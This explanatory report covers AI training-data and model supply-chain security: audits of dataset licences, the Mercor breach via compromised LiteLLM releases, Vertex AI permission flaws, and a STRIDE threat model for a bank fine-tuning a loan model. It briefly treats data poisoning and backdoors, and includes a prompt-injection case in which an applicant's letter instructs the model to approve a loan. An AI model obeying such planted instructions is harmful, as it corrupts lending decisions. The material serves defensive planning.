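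CycloneDX and SPDX overlap so much that the choice depends mainly on which one the hospital's existing software supports. CycloneDX has been an official Ecma International standard since June 2024, and OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* (2026) explains how to use it with AI. Neither format ensures that a record is true. Vandendriessche and colleagues complain that many such documents contain only what a developer typed in, with no hash or signature that would let anyone check it.

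### How reliable are inherited records?

The hospital can make its own records accurate, but it relies on others' records for events before the delivery. The best evidence on the quality of public records comes from audits of licences, which correspond to the permission field in the hospital's entry.

Mahari and colleagues examined 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning language models. Legal and machine-learning experts looked for the licence each dataset's creators had given it and compared it with the information on three popular websites.

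| Website | No licence listed | More permissive than the creators' terms | Same category as the auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 43% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 35% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 54% |

The auditors found no licence for about 31% of the datasets either, so the websites were not responsible for every gap. The figures for overly permissive licences also count datasets whose creators had set restrictions but for which the website listed no licence.

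The licences that websites did list were often wrong too. Hugging Face listed one for 569 of the datasets, but only 260 of those licences (46%) were in the category that the auditors found. In another 175 cases the auditors could find no licence from the creators. Mahari and colleagues think that many contributors had mistaken the licence for a project's code for a licence for its data. They also found that a dataset's original sources often become hard to trace after several rounds of repackaging, and their volunteers had to read about 500 papers to identify them.

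More recent audits suggest that the problem persists. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined Hugging Face datasets labelled with licences that allow almost any use but require anyone who passes the data on to include the full licence text. The text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets. Only about 28% of the models trained on datasets with complete notices kept those notices. Most of the GitHub applications that used these models had their own licence documents in order, so the practice of including these documents with software hasn't yet spread to data.

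Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Of these chains, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. Where a dataset's licence imposed conditions such as non-commercial use, fewer than 7% of the chains preserved them through to the application. A few popular datasets appear in many chains, so these figures describe the most widely used data better than the typical dataset.

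A false permission record can be expensive. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated labelled as free to use. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, BloombergGPT was among the models trained on it, so training in-house didn't protect Bloomberg from a false record. Anthropic, which had also used the collection, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

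A licence is short, public and legally important, so suppliers are unlikely to take more care over a collection date or a list of transformations. Errors in licences therefore suggest that these other records may also be wrong, though they don't show that anyone has poisoned the data.

Many models have no data record to inherit. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data. Jewitt and colleagues traced 243 models and 1,709 applications back to ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs. If someone found poisoned data in it, these would be easy to identify, but the owners of many other affected models would have no way of knowing.

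If a hospital uses a model whose training data it doesn't know, it should write "unknown" in the training-data field instead of leaving it blank. When staff learn that a data source was poisoned, they can then search for models with unknown training data as well as those known to have used the source, and decide which ones do work too important to risk leaving them running.

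## A breached data supplier, and how buyers can check suppliers

A data supplier often knows a good deal about its customers' plans, because customers who want useful examples have to explain what their models do badly, which tasks to cover and how to judge an answer. The supplier keeps these instructions on its own systems. In March 2026 a cyberattack hit Mercor, a San Francisco company that makes training data for several of the largest AI developers. The attackers did not have to break into any of the developers' systems to get whatever they took.

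### What Mercor sells

Mercor hires engineers, lawyers, doctors, bankers and other specialists as contractors to produce training data. Mercor's customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). These companies already have enormous amounts of web text and pay Mercor for material that is scarce there, such as a lawyer's assessment of a model's legal reasoning.

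Mercor also sells reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives feedback. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a November 2026 investigation of the data trade, gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. The supplier builds a copy of the slide program, and experts write a marking scheme. The model then makes thousands of slide decks and learns to make ones that score well.

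A single order can be quite small. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* describes a guide in which Mercor reported on further training of one of Alibaba's Qwen models with 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. These are Mercor's own figures, but they help explain why developers want to keep such tasks secret.

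A marking scheme also shows a rival what the developer considers a good answer and which weaknesses it is trying to fix. Because Mercor worked for several competitors at once, a single theft could expose the methods of all of them.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

The attack began with a tool that companies install to make themselves safer. The Next Web reconstructs the steps from analyses by several security companies:

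1. A group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws. This gave the group the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services.
2. The group used those details to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers install packages. The Next Web gives the date as 27 March.
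3. On any machine that ran them, the malicious versions searched for passwords, access keys and database logins and sent them to the attackers. One version ran when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. The other ran every time Python started.
4. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. Mercor was among the companies affected.

At the time, people were downloading LiteLLM 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times every 40 minutes on average. Many of these downloads would have been of older, harmless versions, but even a small share of the malicious version would have given the attackers many stolen passwords to try.

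The last step, from stolen credentials to Mercor's files, is the least well documented. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleges that the LiteLLM incident was the entry point, which fits what the malware was built to steal. The Next Web does not report which of Mercor's credentials the attackers obtained or what those credentials gave access to.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the attackers claimed

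On 30 March, Lapsus$, a cybercriminal group, claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. Security researchers believe Lapsus$ was working with TeamPCP. The next day, Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, along with "thousands" of other companies. Most of the other details come from people with a stake in the case.

| What the attackers may have taken | Basis |
|---|---|
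| About four terabytes in total | Claim by Lapsus$, repeated in court filings |
| 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Court filings and the attackers' claims |
| Names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people | Lawsuits against Mercor |
| Material from Slack, and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems | A sample of allegedly stolen data that the news site TechCrunch reviewed |
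| Customers' labelling rules and training methods | Press reports that this was possible |

The four-terabyte total is a poor measure of the harm to Mercor's customers. If the breakdown is right, almost three-quarters of the data is video and identity documents. A developer's complete marking instructions might take up only a few megabytes, so the most valuable loss could be a tiny fraction of the total.

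Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* concludes from the sample that the theft very likely exposed sensitive information about Mercor's customers, but Kannegieter says in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it is unclear how much annotated data or how many trade secrets leaked. His caution seems right, because the sample suggests that the attackers had some internal messages but doesn't show what the messages contained.

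Kannegieter also reports that the data was on sale for an alleged $1 million, and that the seller could sell it to more than one buyer. Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. If the stolen files include even a few days of finished work, a buyer would get that work for less than it cost to make.

### Customers, courts and investors

Meta paused all its work with Mercor within days. A spokesperson later confirmed the pause and said Meta was investigating, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI also investigated but continued its projects with Mercor. Anthropic had made no public comment by early April.

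By 23 April, plaintiffs had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor. They allege that the breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of their computers. They also make claims unrelated to the breach, including that Mercor trained customers' models on material that may belong to other companies. If that is true, the permission field in those customers' own catalogues might be wrong. Mercor says it strongly disputes the "speculative claims in these lawsuits" and that it complies with the law.

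Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) says that Mercor had not reported the attack to state attorneys general as of 9 April, and that this may have broken the law. The notice is from a law firm looking for clients, which stands to gain from a lawsuit.

The breach has not stopped Mercor from growing. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and that about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. Meta's pause was still in force in July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor was in early talks with investors that month at twice its valuation of the previous October. Mercor might have grown faster with Meta's business, but a buyer should not assume that the fear of losing customers will keep a supplier careful.

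### The dispute over Chinese customers

In August 2026 the American edition of Forbes reported that Mercor and other US data companies were also selling to Chinese AI developers. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian summary of the investigation, says some of the contracts covered standardised datasets that a supplier can sell to many buyers. The trade faces few legal restrictions, unlike the export of advanced chips.

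Forbes described messages that suggested purchases by an Alibaba employee, but it did not identify what was bought. In November, ChinaTalk reported that data it had seen showed Mercor selling software-engineering environments to Alibaba. EconoTimes treats the two findings separately and notes that Mercor's guide to training the Qwen model does not mention a sale to Alibaba.

American politicians had already objected. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), 观察者网's Chinese account of a New York Post report, quotes Republican congressman Michael McCaul as arguing that companies that want US government contracts shouldn't help develop AI for firms on a Pentagon list. Mercor had reportedly won such a contract in July.

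Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of two rival companies, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticised Mercor in December. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had Chinese clients but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Forbes had put the Chinese share at 2% for the second quarter, but the two figures may cover different periods. Mercor seems to want more Chinese business, since The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* says it plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking clients there, including Chinese developers.

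None of these reports shows that Mercor gave a Chinese client another customer's confidential data. But a supplier can pass on some of what it has learned without copying a file. ChinaTalk explains that a company that has built a slide-making environment for one developer knows which mistakes to avoid when it builds a similar one for a competitor. American developers may pay up to four or five times as much for an exclusive product, but the supplier's staff will still remember what they learned while building it.

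### LiteLLM's second compromise

In October 2026 attackers again distributed malware through LiteLLM. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but didn't revoke the key, so anyone who had copied the key could still use it.

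In October an attacker used it to enter LiteLLM's systems and take an access token that gave control of all the project's code repositories. The attacker then released version 1.107.0, which stole credentials from the machines that installed it. This version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run. Criminals do this to use costly AI services at the victim's expense.

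If LiteLLM was still being downloaded at the rate reported in March, it was downloaded about 270,000 times in two hours, and most of those downloads were of an older, unaffected version. The 49,000 downloads are not a count of victims, because one organisation can account for many downloads and no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

Police in Australia have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

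### A theft, with no evidence of poisoning

The Mercor case concerns confidentiality. None of these accounts reports that anyone altered the training data Mercor delivered, so it would be wrong to cite the case as an example of data poisoning.

A customer still has reason to check its data, because someone who can read a supplier's files may also be able to change them. Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that a few hundred altered examples could be enough for a simple backdoor. Someone who had broken into only Mercor could not have changed files that a customer had already copied to its own storage. The customer should look more closely at whatever Mercor delivered after the break-in and before the stolen credentials were replaced. If it kept hashes of earlier deliveries, it can also check whether a dataset that Mercor sends again has changed.

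A training-data catalogue would have helped customers work out which datasets the thieves might have, but it would not have stopped the theft. It would also have missed some of the most sensitive material, because it lists what a customer received from the supplier, not the marking schemes and instructions the customer sent. A customer should keep a similar record of everything it sends to a supplier, including any passwords for its own systems, so that it knows what to replace after a breach.

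### The eight agencies' advice as a procedure for buyers

The March 2026 guidance from NCSC New Zealand and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States covers the supply chain for AI data, models, software and services. It lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise. A buyer of training data could turn the relevant parts into six steps.

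1. *Investigate the supplier before signing.* The agencies tell buyers to examine a supplier's security, how it handles data, and the companies and software that it depends on in turn. A customer that did this might have learned that Mercor used LiteLLM. It would probably not have objected, since LiteLLM was popular and had no public history of such attacks. A more useful question would have been how much of Mercor's data an intruder could reach with one stolen password. If the answer had led Mercor to divide up its systems, this step would have **limited** the theft.

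2. *Put the protections in the contract.* The agencies suggest terms that restrict what a supplier may do with a customer's data, keep it in a separate part of the cloud and give the customer a right to audit. Separate storage would have **limited** the loss if each store had its own credentials. The agencies also advise removing unnecessary data. The contract could apply this to the supplier by making it delete instructions and finished work soon after delivery, because thieves can't steal files that no longer exist. A restriction on reuse would not have affected the theft, but it would have settled in advance whether Mercor could adapt a customer's tasks for someone else.

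3. *Require prompt reports of incidents.* Suppliers, and their own suppliers, should report incidents when they discover them. An early report from Mercor would have **limited** the harm by letting customers change shared passwords and stop sending new material. In October the attacker was trying out stolen credentials within hours, so a report the next day might have come too late to protect them. The contract should also count an exposed key as an incident, even if nobody seems to have used it, and require proof that the supplier has revoked it. Such a rule might have **prevented** the second LiteLLM attack.

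4. *Keep inventories.* The agencies recommend bills of materials for both AI components and ordinary software. An inventory would have let Mercor find the machines with the malicious versions quickly, but the passwords on them might already have been gone. For customers it would mostly have **documented** the harm. The inventory has to list everything installed on a machine, including packages that other packages bring with them. Microsoft found that the October malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program in use had nothing to do with LiteLLM.

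5. *Isolate and test outside data.* New data should go onto a separate system, where automated tools look for malicious content and signs of poisoning. The customer moves it to its main systems only after it has passed. This would have done **nothing** about the theft, because the stolen data was on Mercor's systems. It is a defence against the poisoning that a similar intruder might attempt, and the agencies say that attackers are already poisoning AI training data.

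6. *Check hashes.* The agencies repeat the warning that a hash can't reveal changes made before publication. The malicious LiteLLM releases are an example. The attackers published them through the project's own channels, so a hash computed from the published file would have matched. Hashes of delivered datasets would have **documented** whether Mercor's data changed later, and would not have kept anyone from reading it.

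Mercor itself could have avoided the March infection by applying the fifth step to software. The malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes in March and two hours in October, so a company that waits a day before installing new releases would have avoided both. A company could also block unexpected upgrades by installing only approved versions whose hashes it has recorded. The agencies advise companies to verify and scan software but do not propose a waiting period. New releases often fix security flaws, so a company that waits also needs a way to install urgent fixes sooner.

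A customer can demand these precautions but can't carry them out on a supplier's machines. It can, however, limit what it gives the supplier. A developer could divide a project among several suppliers, so that none of them sees all of it, or keep the marking scheme and send out only the tasks. It could also do the most revealing work in-house, though Bloomberg's experience suggests that this would take more staff and time. Meta's pause illustrates the need for another precaution in the guidance, a contract that provides for continuity. A developer that may have to stop using a supplier overnight needs another source of data unless its project can wait.

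### Security certificates and public summaries

Suppliers commonly offer a security certificate as evidence that they are careful. It shows that an assessor accepted certain controls at a certain time. A buyer should ask for the full assessment, find out who carried it out and who paid for it, and check that it covers the systems that will store the buyer's data. Even a sound assessment can miss an error like LiteLLM's in May, because staff may once forget to follow a written rule to revoke exposed keys. A buyer can learn more from evidence of how the company handled a real incident, such as a log showing when it revoked a key, than from the rule.

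A buyer may also learn little from a computer-security certificate about the people who handle its account. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that an early employee who led the Anthropic account had embezzled company money. Mercor's chief executive told staff that the company had dismissed the person responsible. The reported theft was of money, not data, but a customer could reasonably ask who manages its project, what that person can open, and whether anyone reviews that access.

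The EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 require public summaries of training data. A buyer can compare such a summary with a salesperson's claims and ask about any differences. But the buyer can't use the summary to trace a poisoned delivery unless it identifies individual files, and a list of data sources doesn't show whether the company protects its passwords.

### Signed statements from a breached supplier

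Mercor could sign a provenance statement saying that its contractors wrote a set of tasks in June, that they own the text or have permission to use it, and that Mercor has not sold the set to anyone else. The buyer can't confirm most of these claims from the files, but if the statement is false, it would help the buyer in court.

A breach weakens these statements. The law firm's notice lists API keys and other secrets among the data thieves may have taken from Mercor. If a supplier keeps its signing key on the systems that are breached, a thief could sign altered data in the supplier's name, and the data would pass every check. The buyer should ask where the supplier keeps the key. After a breach, the buyer should also ask the supplier to confirm, through a channel the thief doesn't control, everything it signed between the break-in and when it replaced the key.

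### Samples and full inspections

The buyer should choose a sample at random from the full delivery, because a sample that the supplier picks shows only the supplier's best work. If a set of 2,000 tasks contains 20 bad ones, a buyer that inspects 100 tasks has about a 64% chance of finding at least one bad task. If only five are bad, the chance falls to about 23%.

Expert-written data is easier to check than web text because there is often little enough of it to read in full. At 15 minutes each, the 1,928 tasks in Mercor's guide would take one reviewer 482 hours, or about 12 working weeks. That is a lot of work for a model that plans canteen menus but seems reasonable for a medical model. The reviewer needs enough expertise to recognise a subtly wrong answer, and may still mistake a trigger phrase for ordinary wording.

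The agencies also suggest training several models on different datasets, or parts of one, and comparing the results. If the model trained on one supplier's data behaves differently, the buyer has reason to examine that data more closely. The comparison can catch poor or biased data and some kinds of poisoning, but it will usually miss a backdoor, for the same reason that held-out tests do. The agencies add that the comparison is useless if someone has also tampered with the data used as the standard.

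### Audit rights

An audit right lets a customer examine the supplier's actual practice, but the customer has to obtain that right before anything goes wrong. Mercor hired outside investigators and said it would share the investigators' findings with those affected. A customer with an audit right could ask for evidence instead of depending on that promise, including the access logs for its own project, a list of the files the intruder could have opened, and proof that Mercor had replaced the stolen credentials.

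The supplier can fairly refuse to show one customer another's data, so the contract might assign the checks to an independent auditor who reports to each customer separately. A hospital that buys one small dataset may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause. It can choose a supplier that already offers one, or send only material whose theft it could tolerate.

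## Threat-modelling a managed cloud training service

A customer of a managed training service can't look inside the machines that train its model. It can only control what crosses its connection to the service and monitor its own side. Marshall and colleagues advise customers to threat-model that connection. They also tell reviewers to collect news stories about attacks on similar services and work out what each attack would have done to their own. Google's Vertex AI, a cloud platform for training and running models, is a good place to start because two teams of security researchers have published detailed attacks on it.

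### Two flaws in Vertex AI

Google groups a customer's files, databases and models into a "project". Vertex AI trains models outside that project, on machines in a project that Google owns. A training job therefore needs an identity (an account under which a program acts) with permission to fetch the customer's data, and Google supplies one automatically. *ModeLeak*, a 2024 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how much that identity could access.

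Vertex AI lets users run their own code in a custom training job. The researchers ran a job that gave them remote control of the machine, and then obtained the credentials of the job's identity. These let them read every table in the project's main database service, and read, overwrite or delete all of the project's stored files. They needed only the permission to start a custom job. A bank that gave a junior analyst this permission might not have realised that it also gave them access to its payroll data.

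The other flaw involved finished models, which on Vertex AI can come with software that runs when the customer deploys them. The researchers altered that software in a model of their own, as an attacker might before uploading one to a public collection, and deployed it in a test project. The identity that ran the software had read-only access, but this covered every other model deployed in the project. The researchers copied them all, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which are the extra parameters that fine-tuning produces. Google's console had disabled the export button for those models.

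Google has since fixed both flaws, but Unit 42 doesn't explain how, so customers can't tell from the report whether Google reduced the permissions or only blocked the routes the researchers used. Unit 42 advises customers to keep test models in a separate environment from live ones, let very few people deploy models, and check every model before deploying it. Palo Alto Networks sells products for this kind of work, but the advice is sound without them.

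### Similar findings in 2026

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw that let an outsider replace a customer's model during upload. The flaw was in Google's Python library for sending models to Vertex AI. If the programmer did not name a storage area, the library generated a name from the customer's project ID and region. Storage names are unique across Google's cloud, so an attacker who guessed the name could create that storage area first. The library checked that the storage area existed but not who owned it, and would then send the model to the attacker.

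The attacker's program then had about two and a half seconds to swap the model before Google's service collected it, and in the researchers' test it needed 1.4 seconds. The replacement contained code that ran as soon as the service loaded it. A hash recorded before the upload would have exposed the swap, but only if the service had checked the hash before loading the file.

Unit 42 reported the flaw in March 2026. Google first added a random value to the storage name, and on 15 April it released a version that also checks ownership. According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), the researchers saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Customers have to install the new version themselves.

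The credentials captured in this test belonged to an account with the same name as the one in the 2024 model theft, and the account could again read models from other deployments. Neither report explains why. Google may have left the account's broad permissions in place in 2024, or a later change may have restored them. Either way, a customer should test what an account can reach after a fix instead of assuming that the fix removed its permissions.

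Unit 42's *Double Agents*, also from 2026, shows that the default identity of an AI agent deployed by a customer on Vertex AI could read every file in the customer's storage. Google rewrote its documentation to explain which identities the platform uses, and recommended that customers replace the default with their own account, limited to the permissions the agent needs. This leaves much of the work to customers, and the busiest ones are probably the least likely to do it. XM Cyber's *Double agent service agent privilege escalation in Google Vertex AI* describes two more ways for a user with minimal permissions to take over one of Google's powerful accounts.

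All of this research concerns Google, so it can't show whether Amazon's or Microsoft's platforms are safer. In the X-Force Red exercises on those platforms, the attackers got in with customers' own credentials and didn't need a platform flaw.

### A bank that fine-tunes a loan model

Suppose a bank called Northmere wants a language model that reads a loan application and its supporting letters and estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank has records of 300,000 past loans but nobody who can train the model, so it uses a managed service.

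Microsoft advises teams to list what they want to protect before they think about attacks, and to describe the system as it really runs, not as the design documents show it. Northmere wants to protect its applicants' records, the correctness of its loan decisions, the model itself, and its ability to keep lending. The system works like this:

1. *Data store.* Past applications sit in a database on the bank's own network. Every quarter, a program removes names and account numbers and exports the rest.
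2. *Upload area.* The program copies the export to storage in the bank's cloud account.
3. *Training job.* The provider's machines read the export and fine-tune a base model on it.
4. *Model store.* The job writes the finished model to a different storage area in the bank's account.
5. *Live service.* The provider's machines load the model. The bank's loan system sends them new applications and receives scores.
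6. *Logs.* The provider's machines send a record of each action to a log store on the bank's network.

The upload area and the model store belong to the bank's account, but the provider runs the machines that host them. Data or commands cross a trust boundary in five places, and at each one both sides present some proof of who they are.

| Trust boundary | Identities and keys from the bank | Identities and keys from the provider |
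|---|---|---|
| 1. Bank's network and upload area | Password or token of the upload account | Certificate that identifies the storage service |
| 2. Upload area and training job | Training account that can read one folder, and the key that decrypts the export | The service's own identity, which starts the job and requests the key |
| 3. Model store and the provider's machines | One account for writing models, another for reading them, and the bank's signature on each approved model | Identities of the training job and the live service |
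| 4. Loan system and live service | Access key of the loan system | Certificate that identifies the live service |
| 5. The provider's machines and log store | Certificate of the log store, and a token that the bank issues for adding entries | Identity of each program that sends entries |

The default identities in *ModeLeak* and *Double Agents* would appear in the right-hand column, but a team that listed only its own passwords would miss them.

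### Applying STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the 1990s and named after six kinds of threat. Spoofing means pretending to be another person or system, and tampering means altering data or code. Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove who did it. Information disclosure exposes data to someone who shouldn't see it, denial of service makes a system unavailable, and elevation of privilege gives someone powers that the owner never granted.

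A reviewer goes through all six at every boundary. Northmere's review might produce this:

| Boundary | Kind of threat | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload | Spoofing | An attacker creates a storage area with the name that the bank's program expects | Check who owns the storage before each upload |
| | Tampering | An intruder adds doctored applications to the export | Compare every file with hashes made on the bank's network |
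| | Repudiation | An employee denies having uploaded a bad file | Give each employee a personal account and log uploads at the bank |
| | Information disclosure | A wrong setting makes the upload area public | Forbid public storage throughout the bank's cloud account |
| | Denial of service | An intruder deletes the export before training | Keep the original on the bank's network |
| | Elevation of privilege | A thief uses the upload password to read earlier exports | Let the upload account add files but not read them |
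| 2. Training | Spoofing | Another job poses as the bank's and requests the data | Release data only to the bank's own training account |
| | Tampering | A compromised library adds examples to the training batches | Require a training record that someone can replay |
| | Repudiation | The provider denies having used the wrong base model | Require a signed statement of the base model, data and settings |
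| | Information disclosure | Code in the job sends applications to an outside address | Block the job's outbound traffic |
| | Denial of service | An intruder starts hundreds of jobs and exhausts the bank's quota | Limit the number of jobs each account can start |
| | Elevation of privilege | Code in the job takes over an identity that can read all the bank's files | Replace the default identity with one that can read a single folder |
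| 3. Model store | Spoofing | A downloaded model passes for one that the bank trained | Load only models that carry the bank's signature |
| | Tampering | An intruder changes the model file after approval | Check the file's hash each time the service loads it |
| | Repudiation | Nobody admits to having approved a faulty model | Have two named people sign each release |
| | Information disclosure | Software in one deployed model copies the others | Run each sensitive model in its own account |
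| | Denial of service | An intruder deletes the only copy of the model | Keep a copy with another company or at the bank |
| | Elevation of privilege | The model file contains code that takes over the live service's identity | Accept only file formats that can't contain code |
| 4. Live service | Spoofing | A thief sends requests with the loan system's access key | Accept requests only from the bank's network and replace the key often |
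| | Tampering | Someone alters a score on its way to the bank | Use an encrypted connection that authenticates both ends |
| | Repudiation | The provider denies having returned a particular score | Record each request, score and model version at the bank |
| | Information disclosure | Someone extracts past applications through repeated queries | Limit queries and return only a score |
| | Denial of service | An outage stops all loan decisions | Have loan officers ready to take over |
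| | Elevation of privilege | An applicant's letter contains instructions that make the model approve the loan | Have a person approve every large loan |
| 5. Logs | Spoofing | An intruder writes false entries in another program's name | Issue a separate logging token to each program |
| | Tampering | An intruder deletes the entries that record a theft | Send entries immediately to an append-only store at the bank |
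| | Repudiation | An administrator claims that a colleague used a shared account | Ban shared accounts |
| | Information disclosure | Log entries contain applicants' incomes | Remove application text before logging |
| | Denial of service | An intruder fills the log until it stops recording | Raise an alarm when storage runs low or entries stop |
| | Elevation of privilege | A thief finds a password in the log and uses it elsewhere | Scan entries for passwords and replace any that appear |

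Thirty threats are too many to tackle at once. Microsoft recommends ranking threats by impact and warns against multiplying impact by likelihood, since something that happens once in a million uses may happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide product. Ranking by impact also suits Northmere. At 1,000 applications a day, the bank would see a one-in-a-million event only about once every three years, but an attacker with a backdoor can choose how often the event happens. Northmere should begin with tampering during training and with anything that could expose all 300,000 records.

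The table has gaps because a review of the boundaries can miss errors that occur before the first one. None of these controls would catch, for instance, a dishonest loan officer who had been entering false repayment records for years. Some controls are also much weaker than others. Checking who owns a storage area takes one line of code and gives a definite answer, while a replayable training record depends on methods that few providers offer.

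### Who might attack from the provider's side

Most of these controls work only if the provider enforces them. Northmere can find out how much that matters by repeating the exercise with three attackers: criminals who have broken into an honest provider, a rogue employee of the provider, and the provider itself.

| Control | Honest provider, after a break-in | Rogue employee | Malicious company |
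|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for training, live models and other data | Survives unless the intruder controls the systems that manage all accounts | Survives if the employee can enter only one of the accounts | Fails |
| Minimal permissions | Survives against a stolen job identity | Survives if the employee can't change permissions | Fails |
| Customer-held keys | Survive for stored data, but not for data in use | The same | Survive only for data whose key the bank has never released |
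| Blocked outbound traffic | Survives if the intruder can't change the network settings | Fails if the employee can copy data with an administrator's tools | Fails |
| Customer-held logs | Survive for entries that have already reached the bank | The same, and a sudden gap may reveal the employee | Survive only for events that the bank records itself |

Criminals who steal the training job's identity get one quarter's export if it can read only one folder, but they get everything in the account if Northmere has kept the default identity and that identity can read everything. These two rows of the table are also the easiest to put into practice, because they mostly involve changing settings.

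A rogue employee is harder to plan for because what they can access depends on their job. Someone who repairs disks may see only encrypted files, while someone who debugs failed training jobs may have full access to the machine during a run. Northmere should ask the provider which staff can enter a running job, who approves their entry, and whether it appears in the bank's log. If one engineer can both enter a job and switch off its logging, the bank should plan as if the whole provider were malicious.

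Almost every defence fails against a malicious provider, because the provider assigns the identities, enforces the permissions, runs the network and decides what to write in the log. Northmere would still have its own records of what it uploaded, when it released a key and what scores came back, which might help in court. Beyond that, only the data it never sent would be protected. A bank that seriously suspects its provider should choose another or train in-house, rather than spend more on settings that the provider controls.

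### Why customer-held keys don't protect data during training

Encryption under a customer-held key usually involves two keys, one inside the other:

1. The storage system encrypts the export with a random data key.
2. The bank's key server encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the server. The storage system keeps the encrypted data key next to the files.
3. When training starts, the service sends the encrypted data key to the bank. The bank's server checks the request, decrypts the data key and sends it back.
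4. The training machine uses the data key to decrypt the applications in its memory.

The last step is unavoidable with ordinary encryption, because an encrypted application looks like random noise, and a model can't learn anything useful from that. (An enclave would hide the memory from the machine's operator, though not from every physical attack.)

The keys are still worth having. If Northmere's quarterly training job takes six hours, the bank needs to release the data key for only about 0.3% of the time. Criminals who copy the provider's disks at any other time get files they can't read. The bank's key server also records every request, so Northmere will notice if the service requests the key on a day with no training.

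A malicious company can defeat this by keeping the data key, or the decrypted applications, after the first training run. If Northmere then withdraws the master key, the company can still read the applications, though everyone else is locked out. The finished model also needs protection, since it may have memorised some applications and must stay decrypted while it answers queries.

Northmere should check what a provider means by a "customer-held" key. If the bank manages the key through a web page but the provider stores it, a malicious provider can use it at any time. If the bank runs its own key server instead, it will lose the encrypted files if it loses the master key, and neither training nor the live service can start if the server fails.

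### Who is responsible for what

Even on a managed platform, many tasks need work from both sides. The Vertex AI findings illustrate two of them. Google had to fix the upload library, and customers had to install the new version. Google documented the default identities, and customers had to replace them. Northmere should write down each side's part before it signs:

| Task | The bank's part | The provider's part |
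|---|---|---|
| Training data | Choose, check and hash it | Keep it unchanged and apart from other customers' data |
| Identities | Replace the defaults and remove unused permissions | State exactly what each default identity can reach |
| Software on the bank's machines | Install updates | Fix flaws and announce them promptly |
| Training run | Choose the data order and starting parameters where possible | Use the agreed code, data and base model, and keep a record |
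| Finished model | Test and approve it | Run the approved version and no other |
| Loan decisions | Answer to applicants for all of them | Give notice of anything that might change the scores |

The bank can't transfer the last of these. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses will complain to Northmere, which chose to use the model.

### What the contract should settle

A contract can't stop a malicious company from copying data, but it can stop an honest one from doing things that the bank never wanted. It also gives the bank a claim if something goes wrong. Besides the general checks on a supplier's security, Northmere needs clear terms on five matters:

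- *Retention.* The contract should say how long the provider keeps the export, saved copies of the model, logs and backups. A promise to delete "training data" after 30 days may leave out the text of live applications, which contain equally private information.
- *Reuse.* The provider should not train its own models on the bank's data or let staff read it to improve the product. If loan applications went into a shared model, other customers might be able to extract them. The term should cover the bank's prompts and scores as well as its files.
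- *Deletion.* The bank can't verify that every copy has gone. It can withdraw its master key, which makes leftover encrypted copies unreadable, and it can require a signed confirmation that names the backups and the fine-tuned model. Deleting the export does not remove what the model has memorised.
- *Location.* Data may be stored in one country, processed in another and visible to support staff in a third. The contract should limit all three. A foreign government may be able to compel a provider to hand over data even when the machines are elsewhere, so the bank should also ask where the company is based.
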